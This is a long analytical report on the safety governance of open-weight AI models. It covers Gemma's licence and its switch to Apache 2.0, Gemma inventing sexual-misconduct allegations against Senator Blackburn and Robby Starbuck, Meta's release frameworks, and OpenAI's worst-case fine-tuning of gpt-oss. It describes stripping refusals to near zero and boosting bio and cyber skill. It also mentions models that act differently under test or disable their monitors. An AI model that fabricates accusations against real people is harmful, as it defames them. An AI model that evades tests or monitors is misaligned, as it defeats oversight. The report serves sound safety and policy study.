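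Google can enforce rules much more easily on its own services. It uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for breaches of its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, which has many of the same bans.

The best defence of the Gemma terms is that they could influence companies, which are easy to identify, often have lawyers who read licences, and may lose customers if a product breaches one. The terms also gave Google grounds to tell a website that an upload, such as a version of Gemma built for phishing, broke the licence. The site could then delete it without waiting for a court. People who already had the file would keep it, but others would find it harder to get.

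### Why developers disliked the terms

The terms created uncertainty for people who meant no harm. For example, the policy's list of bans includes "making automated decisions" in areas such as finance, employment and housing, but under a heading about content intended to mislead. A bank that openly uses Gemma to sort loan applications may therefore be within the terms, though a cautious lawyer might still tell it to choose another model.

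Safety researchers had a similar problem, because their tests often involve removing a model's refusals. The ban on getting around safety filters has no exception for research, so these researchers risked breaching Gemma's licence.

The restrictions could also apply to models that contained none of Gemma's weights. If a company trained its own model on text written by Gemma so that it performed like Gemma, the new model counted as a derivative, even though Google claimed no rights over the text itself. Google could also update the list of banned uses at any time, so a product that complied at launch might not comply a year later.

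The developer Simon Willison (2025) called the licence "slightly janky". ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of software licences, lists the *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy 2024-02-21* as "Proprietary Free" rather than open source. The Open Source Initiative argued more broadly in *State of the Source at ATO 2025* that custom AI licences often borrow the language of open source and then add restrictions that break its principles.

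Google did at least describe the early models accurately. The analyst firm RedMonk praised it for calling Gemma "open" but not "open source", a term Meta had used for Llama.

### The move to Apache 2.0

Google released the first Gemma 4 models under Apache 2.0 on 2 April 2026. The licence comes from the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that Google has sponsored since 2006, according to Google's *Two decades of The Apache Way* (2026).

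Google wrote in its launch post that it was responding to feedback and wanted developers to work without "restrictive barriers". In its licensing announcement, it gave three reasons for the change: autonomy to modify the models as people saw fit, control to run them privately, and clarity about their rights without studying "prescriptive terms of service". Google also pointed to governments that use Gemma, such as Ukraine's, which has automated some state licensing with it.

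A government has good reason to object when a foreign company claims the right to restrict software remotely. With Gemma 4, Google promised users "complete control" over their models, and the old clause would have been hard to reconcile with that promise.

Developers welcomed the change. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, called it "a huge milestone", according to Slashdot's *Google Announces Gemma 4 Open AI Models, Switches To Apache 2.0 License*. Google did not discuss in either of its announcements what removing the use restrictions would mean for safety.

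Apache 2.0 lets anyone use, change, share or sell the model for any purpose without paying Google. People who pass it on must include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files they changed, but they may put their own changes under different terms. The table compares the two licences for someone who downloads the weights.

| | Gemma 1 to 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Using the model for a crime | Breaks the law and the contract | Breaks the law |
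| Running a legal sexual chatbot | Banned | Allowed |
| Removing the model's refusals | Probably banned | Allowed |
| Passing on use restrictions | Required | Not required |
| Google's power to end the licence | For any breach of the terms | None over lawful copies, except that people who sue over patents in the model lose their patent licence |
| Google's power to change the banned uses | Claimed | None |
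| Remote restriction | Claimed | Not claimed |

### Which terms apply now?

No prohibited use policy appears to apply to downloaded copies of Gemma 4. Google revised the old terms the day before the release, and they now refer Gemma 4 users to that model's own licence. In the Gemma 3 model card, Google's paragraph on malicious use ends by referring readers to the prohibited use policy. Google DeepMind kept most of that paragraph in the Gemma 4 31B card but dropped the reference. The Gemma 4 page also doesn't require people to accept terms before they download the files.

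People who use Gemma 4 on Google's own servers through AI Studio must still follow Google's service terms and its Prohibited Use Policy, according to a reply to Dawid_M in the Google developer forum thread *GEMMA API. Important question*. Writing a phishing email with Gemma 4 on a laptop therefore breaks only the law, while doing it in AI Studio also breaks Google's rules.

Older Gemma models, and models derived from them, keep their old terms. Google says ShieldGemma 2, the image filter built on Gemma 3, is still "subject to Google's prohibited use policies". The old terms give honest developers a reason to move to Gemma 4, but anyone who wants to avoid the restrictions can switch to this more capable model too.

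MedGemma, the medical family based on Gemma 3, has a stricter contract, Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use*. It contains the same duty to pass restrictions on and the same remote clause. The bans in Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* are also nearly identical to Gemma's. But Google added several conditions:

- People who distribute the model must seek approval from health regulators where the law requires it.
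- Nobody may use it in a way that could lead a regulator to treat Google as the "manufacturer" of a medical device.
- Google may end the licence if it reasonably concludes that this is likely, even if the user has broken no other rule.
- Users must cover Google's legal costs and losses if their use of the model injures someone.

These additions protect Google from medical regulators and lawsuits more than they protect the public from deliberate misuse. Google released CellGemma under Apache 2.0, with no use restrictions, even though it predicts how human cells respond to drugs, which is closer to the knowledge needed for a chemical weapon than reading X-rays is. Google seems to have chosen its licences based on its legal exposure and what developers wanted, rather than how dangerous each model might be.

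### Did the change raise the risk?

The licence change probably made almost no difference to severe deliberate harm. A terrorist or a criminal hacker would have ignored the old terms, and Google could rarely have identified them. Google had conceded this about Gemma 1.

The risk may have risen slightly for uses that are harmful but legal, or that the law seldom punishes. A company that wants to sell an abusive chatbot no longer has to worry about Google's policy. A website that receives a complaint can no longer cite a breach of the licence as a reason to remove a model, though it can still remove the model under its own rules. Google also lost the small deterrent of making people log in and agree to terms before they downloaded the files.

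Apache 2.0 may also have helped Gemma spread, and wider use brings more accidents. But the models improved greatly at the same time, so it is impossible to tell how much of the growth in downloads came from the licence. One benefit of the change is that researchers can now attack Gemma 4's safeguards and publish their findings without breaching a contract.

The jump in ability between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 matters far more than the change of licence. The old terms would have added little protection if Gemma 4 was already safe enough to publish, and they would not have made it safe if it wasn't.

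The old terms did not let Google recall a model either. Google could end a licence only for a breach, so it could not have demanded every copy back if it discovered that a model was more dangerous than it had thought. It could have added the newly discovered dangerous use to its list of banned uses, but that would have restrained only people who read the list and chose to follow it.

Google could write a licence that does more to restrain misuse, for example by requiring companies that host a Gemma model to monitor its use and verify their users. Large hosting companies would probably comply, because Google could identify and sue them. The old Gemma terms had no such condition, and Google cannot add one to Gemma 4, because Apache 2.0 permission is irrevocable. To impose one on a future model close to a critical capability level, Google would have to choose a different licence before release.

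## What could Google withdraw when Gemma invented allegations against a senator?

In October 2025 Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, complained that Gemma had invented a sexual misconduct allegation against her. A day later, Google announced that it had removed Gemma from AI Studio, its web service for developers. It kept the model available through its API, which lets other companies' software send requests to Google's servers. Google could not withdraw the copies that people had already downloaded.

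### The complaint and Google's reply

Blackburn first raised the problem on 29 October, at a Senate hearing on government pressure and online speech. She cited false claims generated by Gemma that Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, faced accusations of child rape and that she had publicly defended him. Markham Erickson, a Google vice president, replied that "hallucinations", false statements that a language model presents as fact, were a known issue that Google was working to reduce.

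The next day, in a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, Blackburn (2025) gave a second example. When asked, "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?", Gemma answered with a story set during a 1987 campaign for the state senate, in which a state trooper accused her of non-consensual acts. Nobody had made such an accusation, and she ran for that office in 1998. The links Gemma supplied to news articles led to error pages and unrelated stories.

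A question about whether a politician has been accused of something resembles the start of many real articles about scandals, so a model that predicts likely next words may well describe a scandal even if none occurred. It writes web addresses the same way, without checking that the pages exist.

Blackburn called the answer "an act of defamation" and part of a "consistent pattern of bias against conservative figures". She gave Google a week to explain how it had happened, which tests and filters should have prevented it, and how Google would "remove the defamatory material from Gemma". The last demand was hard to meet because the weights probably do not contain the story as text that someone could delete. Google could train the model to decline such questions, but this would affect only new copies.

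Google responded on X on 31 October. VentureBeat's *Developers beware* quotes the statement, in which Google wrote that people must attest that they are developers to use AI Studio. Google said it had seen reports of non-developers asking Gemma factual questions there and was ending access "to prevent this confusion". Nusca (2025), in *U.S. senator says Google AI model hallucinated sexual assault allegations about her*, reports that Google also described Gemma as "built specifically for the developer and research community".

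VentureBeat identifies the model as Gemma 3. Blackburn's letter gives neither the model's version nor its size, and Gemma 3 models range from 270 million to 27 billion weights, so outsiders cannot repeat the test exactly.

### Bias, or a weak model?

Karan Bhatia, Google's vice president of government affairs, replied in writing on 6 November. According to Axios' *Google responds to Sen. Blackburn in AI "hallucination" clash* (2025), Bhatia called the false answers a technical problem that affects "users across the political spectrum". He suggested that anyone could confirm this by changing the name in the question. He also wrote that small open models like Gemma are not designed to be factual assistants, and that problems arise when a user's question contains a misleading premise.

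Blackburn's two examples do not settle whether Gemma is biased, because both concern conservatives. Starbuck (2025) offers something closer to a comparison in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a lawsuit he had already filed. He alleges that Google's earlier chatbot, Bard, generated arguments for executing him but refused a similar request about the Democratic congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. This is weak evidence about Gemma, because it is one pair of requests to a different product.

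A proper test would involve asking Gemma the same question about several hundred politicians from both parties, many times each, and comparing how often it invented an accusation. Outsiders could run this test without Google's permission because they can download the weights.

Blackburn made a better argument in her second letter, on 19 November. Blackburn (2025) wrote that Gemini did not invent any allegations when asked the same question. She concluded that Google knew how to prevent the problem and had released Gemma without the necessary safeguards.

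The comparison suggests that Google can build a chatbot that handles this question better. But one answer without a false accusation is limited evidence, because a model's answers vary. If Gemini invented an accusation one time in ten, a single test would miss the problem 90% of the time. Some of Gemini's advantage may come from its size, or from web search and filters on Google's servers, which Google cannot include in a small model's weights. However, Google could have trained Gemma to be more cautious about crimes by named people, and the released weights would have included the effects of that training.

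### What the removal changed

| Way to use Gemma 3 | Could Google close it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI Studio's web page | Yes | Google announced its removal on 31 October 2025 |
| Google's API | Yes | Google kept it open |
| Official download pages | Yes | People continued to download Gemma models |
| Copies on other people's computers | No | They kept working |

Blackburn correctly objected that developers had already built the same weights into hundreds of applications, so Google had not contained the model. She said Gemma had reached more than 200 million people, but that figure was probably a count of downloads.

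Still, closing the web page was probably more useful than she acknowledged. The people most likely to believe a false answer are casual users who mistake Gemma for an ordinary chatbot, and few of them would download weights or write software to reach an API. VentureBeat notes that AI Studio is easier for beginners than Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for businesses. Casual users could still use Gemma through another company's app, possibly without knowing it.

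The removal also hurt developers who had done nothing wrong. Google did not tell VentureBeat whether it had saved developers' existing Gemma projects in AI Studio. VentureBeat advised companies to make sure they can preserve their work before a model disappears. The safest way to do that with an open model is to download it, so each time Google withdraws a Gemma model from a server, it gives developers a reason to keep copies it cannot withdraw.

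Gemma was back in AI Studio by 2 April 2026, about five months later, when Google launched Gemma 4 and offered its two larger models there. In November 2026 Google's Gemma site linked to Gemma 4 in AI Studio. The return does not show that Google had fixed the problem, and the Gemma 4 technical report gives no figure for how often the model invents accusations against real people.

### Starbuck's lawsuit

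Starbuck sued Google in Delaware on 22 October 2025, a week before the Senate hearing. He asked for $15 million, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* (2025).

The suit is based on 22 statements from August to October 2025, including invented accusations of rape, a criminal record and a role in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. Starbuck attributes 14 of them to Gemma and most of the others to Gemini. He alleges that his lawyers wrote to Google on 31 July and 12 August, before Google's models generated any of the 22 statements.

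Google first replied that Starbuck's claims mostly concerned errors in Bard that it had addressed in 2023. That does not fit the 22 statements, because Google had retired the Bard name in February 2024. In November Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Starbuck had deliberately misused its tools to produce the statements and had not named anyone who was misled (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*).

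Judge Meghan Adams rejected Google's request on 24 July 2026 in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). She ruled only that Starbuck could conceivably win, which is a low bar, so the case could move to discovery, the stage at which each side has to hand over evidence. Google did not contend that the statements were true, but Adams did not decide whether it was liable for them. Volokh and Bambauer, in *Can AI Libel You?*, describe Delaware's rules for letting a case reach discovery as unusually permissive. They also argue that Section 230, the American law that shields websites from liability for their users' posts, does not cover text that an AI model generates.

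The parties agreed, for this stage of the case, that Starbuck is a public figure. He will therefore have to prove "actual malice", which means that the people responsible at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly ignored the possibility. He has two main kinds of evidence:

- **Warnings to Google.** Besides the two lawyers' letters, Starbuck had complained publicly about Bard in 2023 and 2024. If the letters identified the false claims and the right people read them, they could help show that Google knew about the problem and left it alone.
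- **Gemini's own output.** In September 2025 Gemini generated a statement that Google had deliberately built in a bias against its political opponents. It also gave the number of people who had received false information about Starbuck as 2,843,917.

Adams called the theory behind the second kind "sensational" but would not rule it out before discovery. The second kind is much weaker than the letters. A chatbot normally has no access to its maker's motives or user records, so both statements are probably inventions too. Starbuck's own complaint gives a reason to distrust them, because it describes how Gemma, when questioned further, withdrew its accusations of sexual abuse and then immediately generated new ones of workplace mistreatment.

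Google may still win. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a similar case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, in May 2025, partly because the company had warned users that its chatbot could be wrong. Google says it gives such warnings too, but Adams declined to consider them until there was evidence of what users had seen. Starbuck had also sued Meta over a chatbot's false statements but later dropped the case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). By early December 2026, there was no public sign of a settlement, appeal or further ruling in the Google case.

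Gemma has its own weights, and anyone can run it without Google. The court has not yet had to consider how an open model like this is different. Starbuck's complaint describes Gemma as one of several tools that Google hosts and Gemini powers. Adams repeated the claim about Gemini and referred to all the products together as "Google AI".

The difference could matter later, because Starbuck's case depends partly on showing that Google failed to act. Google objected that he had not explained how it could have fixed the problem, but Adams found no rule requiring him to do so at this stage. Google could at least have closed the AI Studio web page for Gemma in August, as it did in October, but it could not have shut off copies that people had downloaded to their own computers.

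### Why the framework did not apply

The Frontier Safety Framework did not apply here, even if it covers Gemma. Version 3.0, then in force, deals with severe harm from weapons, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and loss of human control. A false accusation is not harm of that kind or scale, though it can ruin someone's life.

Harmful manipulation comes closest, since it also involves false beliefs. That part of the framework covers models so good at changing what people believe and do that someone could use them to cause severe harm. Gemma's answer about Blackburn was a factual error, whether or not anyone found it convincing. A full set of early warning evaluations could have found no dangerous ability in Gemma 3 and still missed this problem.

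False statements about a person instead fall under Google's general content policies. Those policies cover harassment, but the Gemma 4 report's summary of them does not mention defamation or factual accuracy. The licence did not help either, because it restricts what users do, and asking about a senator did not break it.

### How much the case shows about recall

Google has not tested how far it could recall an open model. It closed one of its own services within a day of a senator's complaint but left another open, and it does not seem to have asked anyone to delete copies of the model. By Starbuck's account, Google did much less when a private citizen's lawyers wrote to it that summer.

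Removing Gemma from AI Studio works best against accidental harm, because it stops people who would not go to the trouble of running the model themselves. It would do far less to stop attackers from using a Gemma model that was good at cyber attacks. They would have a strong reason to download the weights, and they would avoid AI Studio anyway because Google can monitor what happens there.

There is a good case that Blackburn's complaint reveals almost nothing about whether it was dangerous to publish Gemma's weights, and that if anything it is mildly reassuring. Small models get many facts wrong, as Bhatia pointed out, and this is a sign of limited knowledge. A model that invents a trooper and gets the year of a campaign wrong is also likely to make mistakes in the technical details of a weapon.

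That is mostly right about Gemma 3's abilities, though a model can be unreliable about people and still be good at programming, where users can test the code by running it. The incident shows more about how well Google anticipated the way people would use Gemma. Google put the model on a public web page and relied on visitors to declare that they were developers, although it was easy to foresee that other people would try it and ask about someone they had heard of.

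## How has Meta decided which models to release openly?

Since February 2025, Meta's written policy has been to withhold any model that would significantly help someone cause a catastrophe, unless safeguards can first reduce the danger. Meta does not appear to have announced withholding any particular model for this reason. Its releases have followed its business plans at least as closely as this policy. It published the weights of its Llama models, kept the first model of its new Muse series on its own servers in April 2026, and went back to publishing weights that August.

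### Working backwards from a catastrophe

Meta (2025) set out the policy in its *Frontier AI Framework*, which took effect on 3 February 2025. It covers Meta's most advanced models and deals only with cyber attacks and with chemical and biological weapons. Meta starts from the harm it wants to prevent and works backwards:

1. Name a catastrophic outcome.
2. Describe a "threat scenario", in which a particular kind of attacker uses a model to bring that outcome about.
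3. Work out which abilities the model would need.
4. Test the model for those abilities and, if it has them all, test whether it could make the scenario possible.

One of the outcomes is a fully automated break-in at a large company that has patched its software and protected its log-ins well. In the matching scenario, the model gets into the network, moves between machines and steals or locks the company's data, for much less than such a service costs on the black market. To do this, it would have to solve complex hacking challenges as reliably as a professional.

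Meta includes an outcome only if it is plausible, catastrophic, "net new" and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Net new" means that the outcome cannot be brought about with existing tools at that scale, at that cost or by that kind of attacker.

The argument for starting with outcomes is that the same ability can do good or harm. A model that finds software flaws helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them, so the ability alone does not show that a release is dangerous. The *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Meta belongs to, describes starting with outcomes as an attempt to account for this dual use.

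Meta then assigns each model to one of three tiers.

| Tier | What the model could do | Release | Security | Further development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Gives no significant help with a threat scenario | Allowed | Depends on how Meta plans to release it | Continues |
| High | Gives significant help, but not enough to carry out a scenario | Not allowed until safeguards reduce the risk to moderate | Only a core research team has access | Continues |
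| Critical | Would "uniquely enable" a scenario, and Meta cannot reduce the risk | Not allowed | Only a few experts have access | Stops until Meta finds adequate safeguards |

Meta could revise a critical rating. It would pause development and look for other barriers between the threat scenario and the catastrophe. If it found one, it would write a new scenario that included the barrier, test the model again and assign it a tier based on the new result. This is sensible when the barrier is real, such as a material that attackers cannot obtain, but it also lets Meta change the test after a model has failed it.

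### What "uniquely enable" compares a model with

The word "uniquely" puts a comparison with existing tools into the definition of danger. A model uniquely enables a scenario when two things are true:

- An attacker who has the model and all existing tools can carry out the scenario.
- An attacker who has only the existing tools cannot.

Suppose another company publishes a model that can break into well-protected networks. If Meta later builds a model with the same ability, it does not meet the second condition, because attackers already have a tool that works and Meta's model does not uniquely enable anything. The outcome may also no longer be "net new", in which case the framework no longer covers it. Meta applied this marginal risk argument when deciding whether a model was dangerous at all, as well as when deciding whether to accept the danger.

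Meta's comparison takes into account who the attacker is and what the attack would cost, which makes it less permissive. If only a government can mount a certain attack today, a model that let a small gang do it would still count.

*Meta's Frontier AI Framework*, by the American advocacy group Center for AI Policy, criticised the word "uniquely" as unclear and as a subtle way of narrowing the thresholds. It also objected that Meta considered only deliberate misuse, at a time when experts expected AI agents to become common. It credited Meta with considering attacks by states as well as by smaller groups.

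The criticism of "uniquely" applies mainly to the critical tier. Meta's ban on release starts one tier lower, at "significant uplift", and a model can give significant help without being the only possible source of it. The weakness of this lower threshold is that nobody could yet put a definitive number on uplift, as Meta conceded in a footnote, so senior managers would make the final judgement.

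### How Meta tested and licensed Llama

Meta released its largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion weights, in July 2024, before it had a framework. The model's technical paper nevertheless describes tests of how much the model helped people. In the test for chemical and biological weapons, pairs of participants with little or moderate skill had six hours to plan a fictional attack, some with only the internet and others with Llama as well. Experts graded the plans, and Meta found no significant benefit from the model.

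To test whether Llama helps people hack, Meta had 62 employees, half experts and half novices, attack a simulated network first without Llama and then with it. Meta again found no significant improvement. On its own, Llama could map a network but was poor at breaking in.

These studies fit the later framework well because they measured what Llama added to the tools people already had. But a small study can miss a modest effect, and someone with a good written plan is still far from having a working weapon.

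Llama 4 followed in April 2025, two months after the framework, and Meta published much less about it. In the model card, Meta concluded that Llama 4 did not create a plausible risk of catastrophic cyber attacks. It described expert-designed tests for chemical and biological weapons without giving scores, and it did not say which tier it had assigned the model to. Readers could therefore see that Meta had followed the general method but could not check the result.

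Meta's licence for Llama 4 mixes commercial conditions with safety rules. Companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must ask Meta for permission. Anyone who distributes Llama has to display "Built with Llama" and start the name of any derived model with "Llama". Meta also denied people and companies based in the European Union rights to the Llama 4 models, which accept images.

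The acceptable use policy attached to the licence forbids crime, malware, fraud, weapons development, military use and the operation of critical infrastructure. In November 2024 Meta exempted American national security agencies and their contractors from the military ban. These rules have the same weakness as Gemma's old terms against someone who has downloaded a copy.

### The turn away from open release, and back

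Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, used to argue that releasing models openly cost the company little. The press report *Zuckerberg signals Meta won't open source all of its 'superintelligence' AI models* quotes him saying in 2024 that "releasing Llama doesn't undercut our revenue" the way it would for closed providers. Meta earned its money from advertising and did not need to sell access to a model.

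By the summer of 2025 Meta had fallen behind its competitors. It invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and created a laboratory called Meta Superintelligence Labs. That July, Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced, but he did not set a rule for deciding.

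The laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 without public weights. It powered Meta's own assistant, and Meta offered other companies only a private preview for selected partners (*Introducing Muse Spark*, 2026). Meta hoped to open-source later versions. The commentary *Life After Llama* called the move away from open weights a significant loss for developers, many of whom had built projects on Llama.

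Four months later Meta changed direction again.

| Model | Released | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | Public, under a Llama licence |
| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | April 2025 | Public, under a Llama licence |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Not public |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August 2026 | Public, under Apache 2.0 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Early September 2026 | Not public at launch |
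| Muse Wonder | 12 October 2026 | Not public at launch |
| Muse Spark Open | 15 October 2026 | Public, under the Muse Model License |

Meta distilled Muse Glimmer, a small model with 30 billion weights, from the larger Muse Spark 1.2, according to ICT Business' *Meta CEO says superintelligence is essential for global economy*. On the day Muse Glimmer was released, Meta also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026).

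The result seems to have been Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the model has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion of them at each step. Meta advertises that it runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers with a combined terabyte of memory. That is expensive for a hobbyist, but a small company or a criminal group could easily afford it. The licence has "limited commercial terms" under which many developers pay nothing.

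### What the second framework changed

Meta replaced its framework on the day it launched Muse Spark. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes the new version as broader and more rigorous, with the same standards for open and closed models. The main test in version 2, published in full as *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, is whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario. The phrase "uniquely enable" remains in only one part of the critical tier.

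The new wording is a smaller change than it seems, since the old high tier already began at significant uplift. The new definition of "net new" matters more. An outcome now counts as net new if attackers could not cause it with existing tools and "without access to general-purpose AI". An outcome therefore no longer falls outside the framework just because a competitor's model already makes it possible. Meta still tests comparable models and considers them when it judges the remaining risk.

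Version 2 also addresses the complaint that Meta considered only misuse. It adds loss of control as a third risk area, which includes models that behave differently when they detect a test and models that disable the systems monitoring them.

Meta relabelled the high tier from "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations", but the requirement is nearly the same. In both versions, Meta must reduce the risk to the moderate level before release. The critical tier became looser, because Meta may now continue developing a model in that tier if it has safeguards that keep the catastrophic risk acceptable.

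Meta commits to fine-tuning a model on dangerous subjects before publishing its weights, to estimate the most an attacker could do with it. Meta must also consider attackers who can remove safeguards through further training. In its first framework, it promised only to take account of how a model's abilities "might be enhanced".

Meta gives some numbers for cyber attacks. It first tries the model on simple hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each. If the model solves fewer than 75% in every category, Meta rates it moderate or lower. This is a cautious first screen, because ten attempts make success much easier. A model that solved a challenge only 13% of the time would reach the mark:

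1 − (1 − 0.13)¹⁰ ≈ 0.75

A model that reaches 75% in any category gets a provisional high rating, and Meta does not deploy it until Meta has finished harder tests. Meta confirms the rating if, for example, the model breaks into a realistic company network from start to finish without setting off an alarm.

Meta's example of an acceptable result for biological weapons is less reassuring. In it, a model refuses or safely answers at least 80% of the requests in a test called BioTIER, and at least 40% when the tester uses typical tricks to get around the refusals, so those tricks could work up to 60% of the time. If Meta follows its own rule about attackers who retrain a model, even a perfect refusal score would count for little with open weights, and Meta could hardly ever openly release a model in the high tier.

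Meta therefore has a clearer written rule for withholding weights than Google does. Unlike Google, it has no exception for open releases, and its Chief AI Officer or its Director of Alignment and Risk must refuse any release, open or closed, whose remaining risk is above moderate. But Meta does not rule out open release as such, and its own staff decide what counts as moderate.

### Did Muse Spark Open pass?

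Meta says in its launch post that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release" and that it gave the model extra safety training because the weights would be public. Meta calls the policy the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, which appears to be a successor to version 2, so the rules may have changed again.

The statement leaves open how the model passed. It may have been too weak to contribute substantially to any threat scenario, in which case the test probably included fine-tuning and the result is fairly strong. Or it may have been capable enough for the high tier and passed because of its safeguards, which users can remove. Meta's emphasis on "strong safeguards" makes the second possibility hard to dismiss.

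Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) concluded that "layered mitigations and deployment safeguards" had reduced catastrophic risks to acceptable levels for release in Meta AI, the company's own assistant. Some of those safeguards work only on Meta's servers, so this earlier assessment does not establish whether the risks of an open release would be acceptable. Under version 2, a move from closed to open release is one of the changes that require Meta to update its report promptly.

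Meta put detailed results in the model card but promised only that the full evaluation report would come "soon". Outside experts therefore could not check that report until the weights could no longer be recalled.

### How close Meta's open models are to its best

Meta released the weights of the strongest Llama models it had ready. In April 2025 it also previewed Behemoth, a larger Llama 4 model, but did not release its weights with the others.

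Muse Spark Open is somewhat behind Meta's hosted models. If it is the open version of Muse Spark 1.2, Meta had the hosted version by 10 August 2026, at least two months before it published the weights. The gap cannot be more than about six months, because the first Muse Spark came out in April. Google's Gemma 4 roughly matched a year-old Gemini model. Meta's largest open model also has about 26 times as many weights as Google's.

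Meta's best models remain closed. Three days before releasing Muse Spark Open, Meta introduced two models built on larger and stronger base models than Muse Spark (*Muse Wonder*, 2026). Developers can use Muse Wonder only through Meta's services, and Meta reserved the fuller version for subscribers to its programming tool. Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, reported that Meta had not said whether it would publish the weights. Meta had not said in September whether it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3 either (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*).

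This pattern looks like a delay of a few months between hosted and open models, but Meta has not committed to such a schedule. Meta also has a new commercial reason to hold back its best models, because it now sells access to its models. Zuckerberg's earlier argument for open release was that Meta did not do so.

### Meta's defence of openness

Zuckerberg's main argument is now about power. In his August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, he calls "balance of power" the foundation of safety. He thinks it would be dangerous to let a few institutions control superintelligence and hope they use it well. In remarks quoted in Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*, he said that restricting open-source AI would be a mistake, but promised to release only "some" open models.

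Zuckerberg also cited competition with China when he called for lower American barriers to open models so that they could compete with Chinese ones, according to Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). There is a need for competitive American open models, at least commercially. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, judged Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model "by quite some margin". Excluding it and Beam, a new model from the American company Reflection, he counted more than 20 Chinese open models better than the best Western one.

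The strength of the Chinese models also supports a marginal risk argument for Meta's release, but version 2 of the framework gives that argument much less weight than version 1 did.

The argument about power is a good reason to worry about a future in which two or three companies own all the capable models, but a weaker reason to release any particular model. A model that helps a small group make a biological weapon gives that group power over everyone else, and other people cannot restore the balance by running the same model. Meta accepts this in its framework, which does not allow it to release a model that dangerous until the risk is reduced to moderate.

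## How did OpenAI test gpt-oss before release, and how does Google's practice compare?

Before OpenAI released its two open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained the larger one to be as useful as possible for biological and cyber attacks. They then tested it and concluded that its capabilities were still below the level at which OpenAI's rules restrict a release. Google has not published a test like this for any Gemma model.

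gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b work only with text and have the Apache 2.0 licence, which Google later chose for Gemma 4. The larger model has 117 billion weights but uses about 5 billion at each step. It fits on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, while the smaller model needs 16 gigabytes. In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still thought more safety tests were necessary, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*.

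### What OpenAI wanted to know

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is the counterpart to Google's Frontier Safety Framework. OpenAI uses it to track three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. It has two danger levels, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI does not deploy a model at High until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks.

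OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the released version of gpt-oss-120b was below High in all three areas. That result does not cover versions that other people fine-tune.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) criticises developers of earlier open models for estimating harm from how often the released model refuses dangerous requests, and cites the first Gemma report as an example. The description fits Gemma 1, but Google later measured Gemma 2's abilities directly.

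Wallace and colleagues therefore asked how capable a well-resourced attacker could make gpt-oss by training it further, and whether the result would be more dangerous than existing open models.

OpenAI's team imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of, for example, several million dollars. That budget is comparable to the computing cost of training gpt-oss-120b itself, which took 2.1 million chip-hours, or about $4.2 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Even so, the team assumed that the attacker could not build such a model from scratch, because that takes expertise as well as computing power.

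OpenAI did not try to maximise gpt-oss's skill at AI self-improvement. It considered the model far from High capability in that area and thought a modest amount of extra training was unlikely to change this.

### How the test worked

The team used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training program strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. The team ran it with the same software OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models.

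One of the training's two aims was to stop the model from refusing unsafe requests. This took little effort, even though the released model had resisted about 98% of known jailbreak prompts in OpenAI's tests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general abilities.

The other aim was to make the model more capable in one dangerous field at a time. The team made one version for biology, with practice in searching the web, and another for hacking, and tested both at the highest reasoning setting.

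Publishing a study like this could help attackers copy it, so Wallace and colleagues described the training only in outline and kept the altered models private.

### Results in biology

OpenAI compared the biology version with human experts on several tests. Most of the tests use harmless laboratory problems as stand-ins for dangerous ones. A "strong expert" in the table scored at the 80th percentile of the experts tested.

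| Test | What the model has to do | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | Answer open questions about biological threats | About 20% | Above |
| Virology troubleshooting | Work out what went wrong in an experiment | 40% on average | Above |
| Tacit knowledge | Answer questions about know-how that is rarely written down | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two |
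| ProtocolQA | Find the mistake in a published laboratory procedure | 42% for the median expert, 54% for a strong one | Below both |
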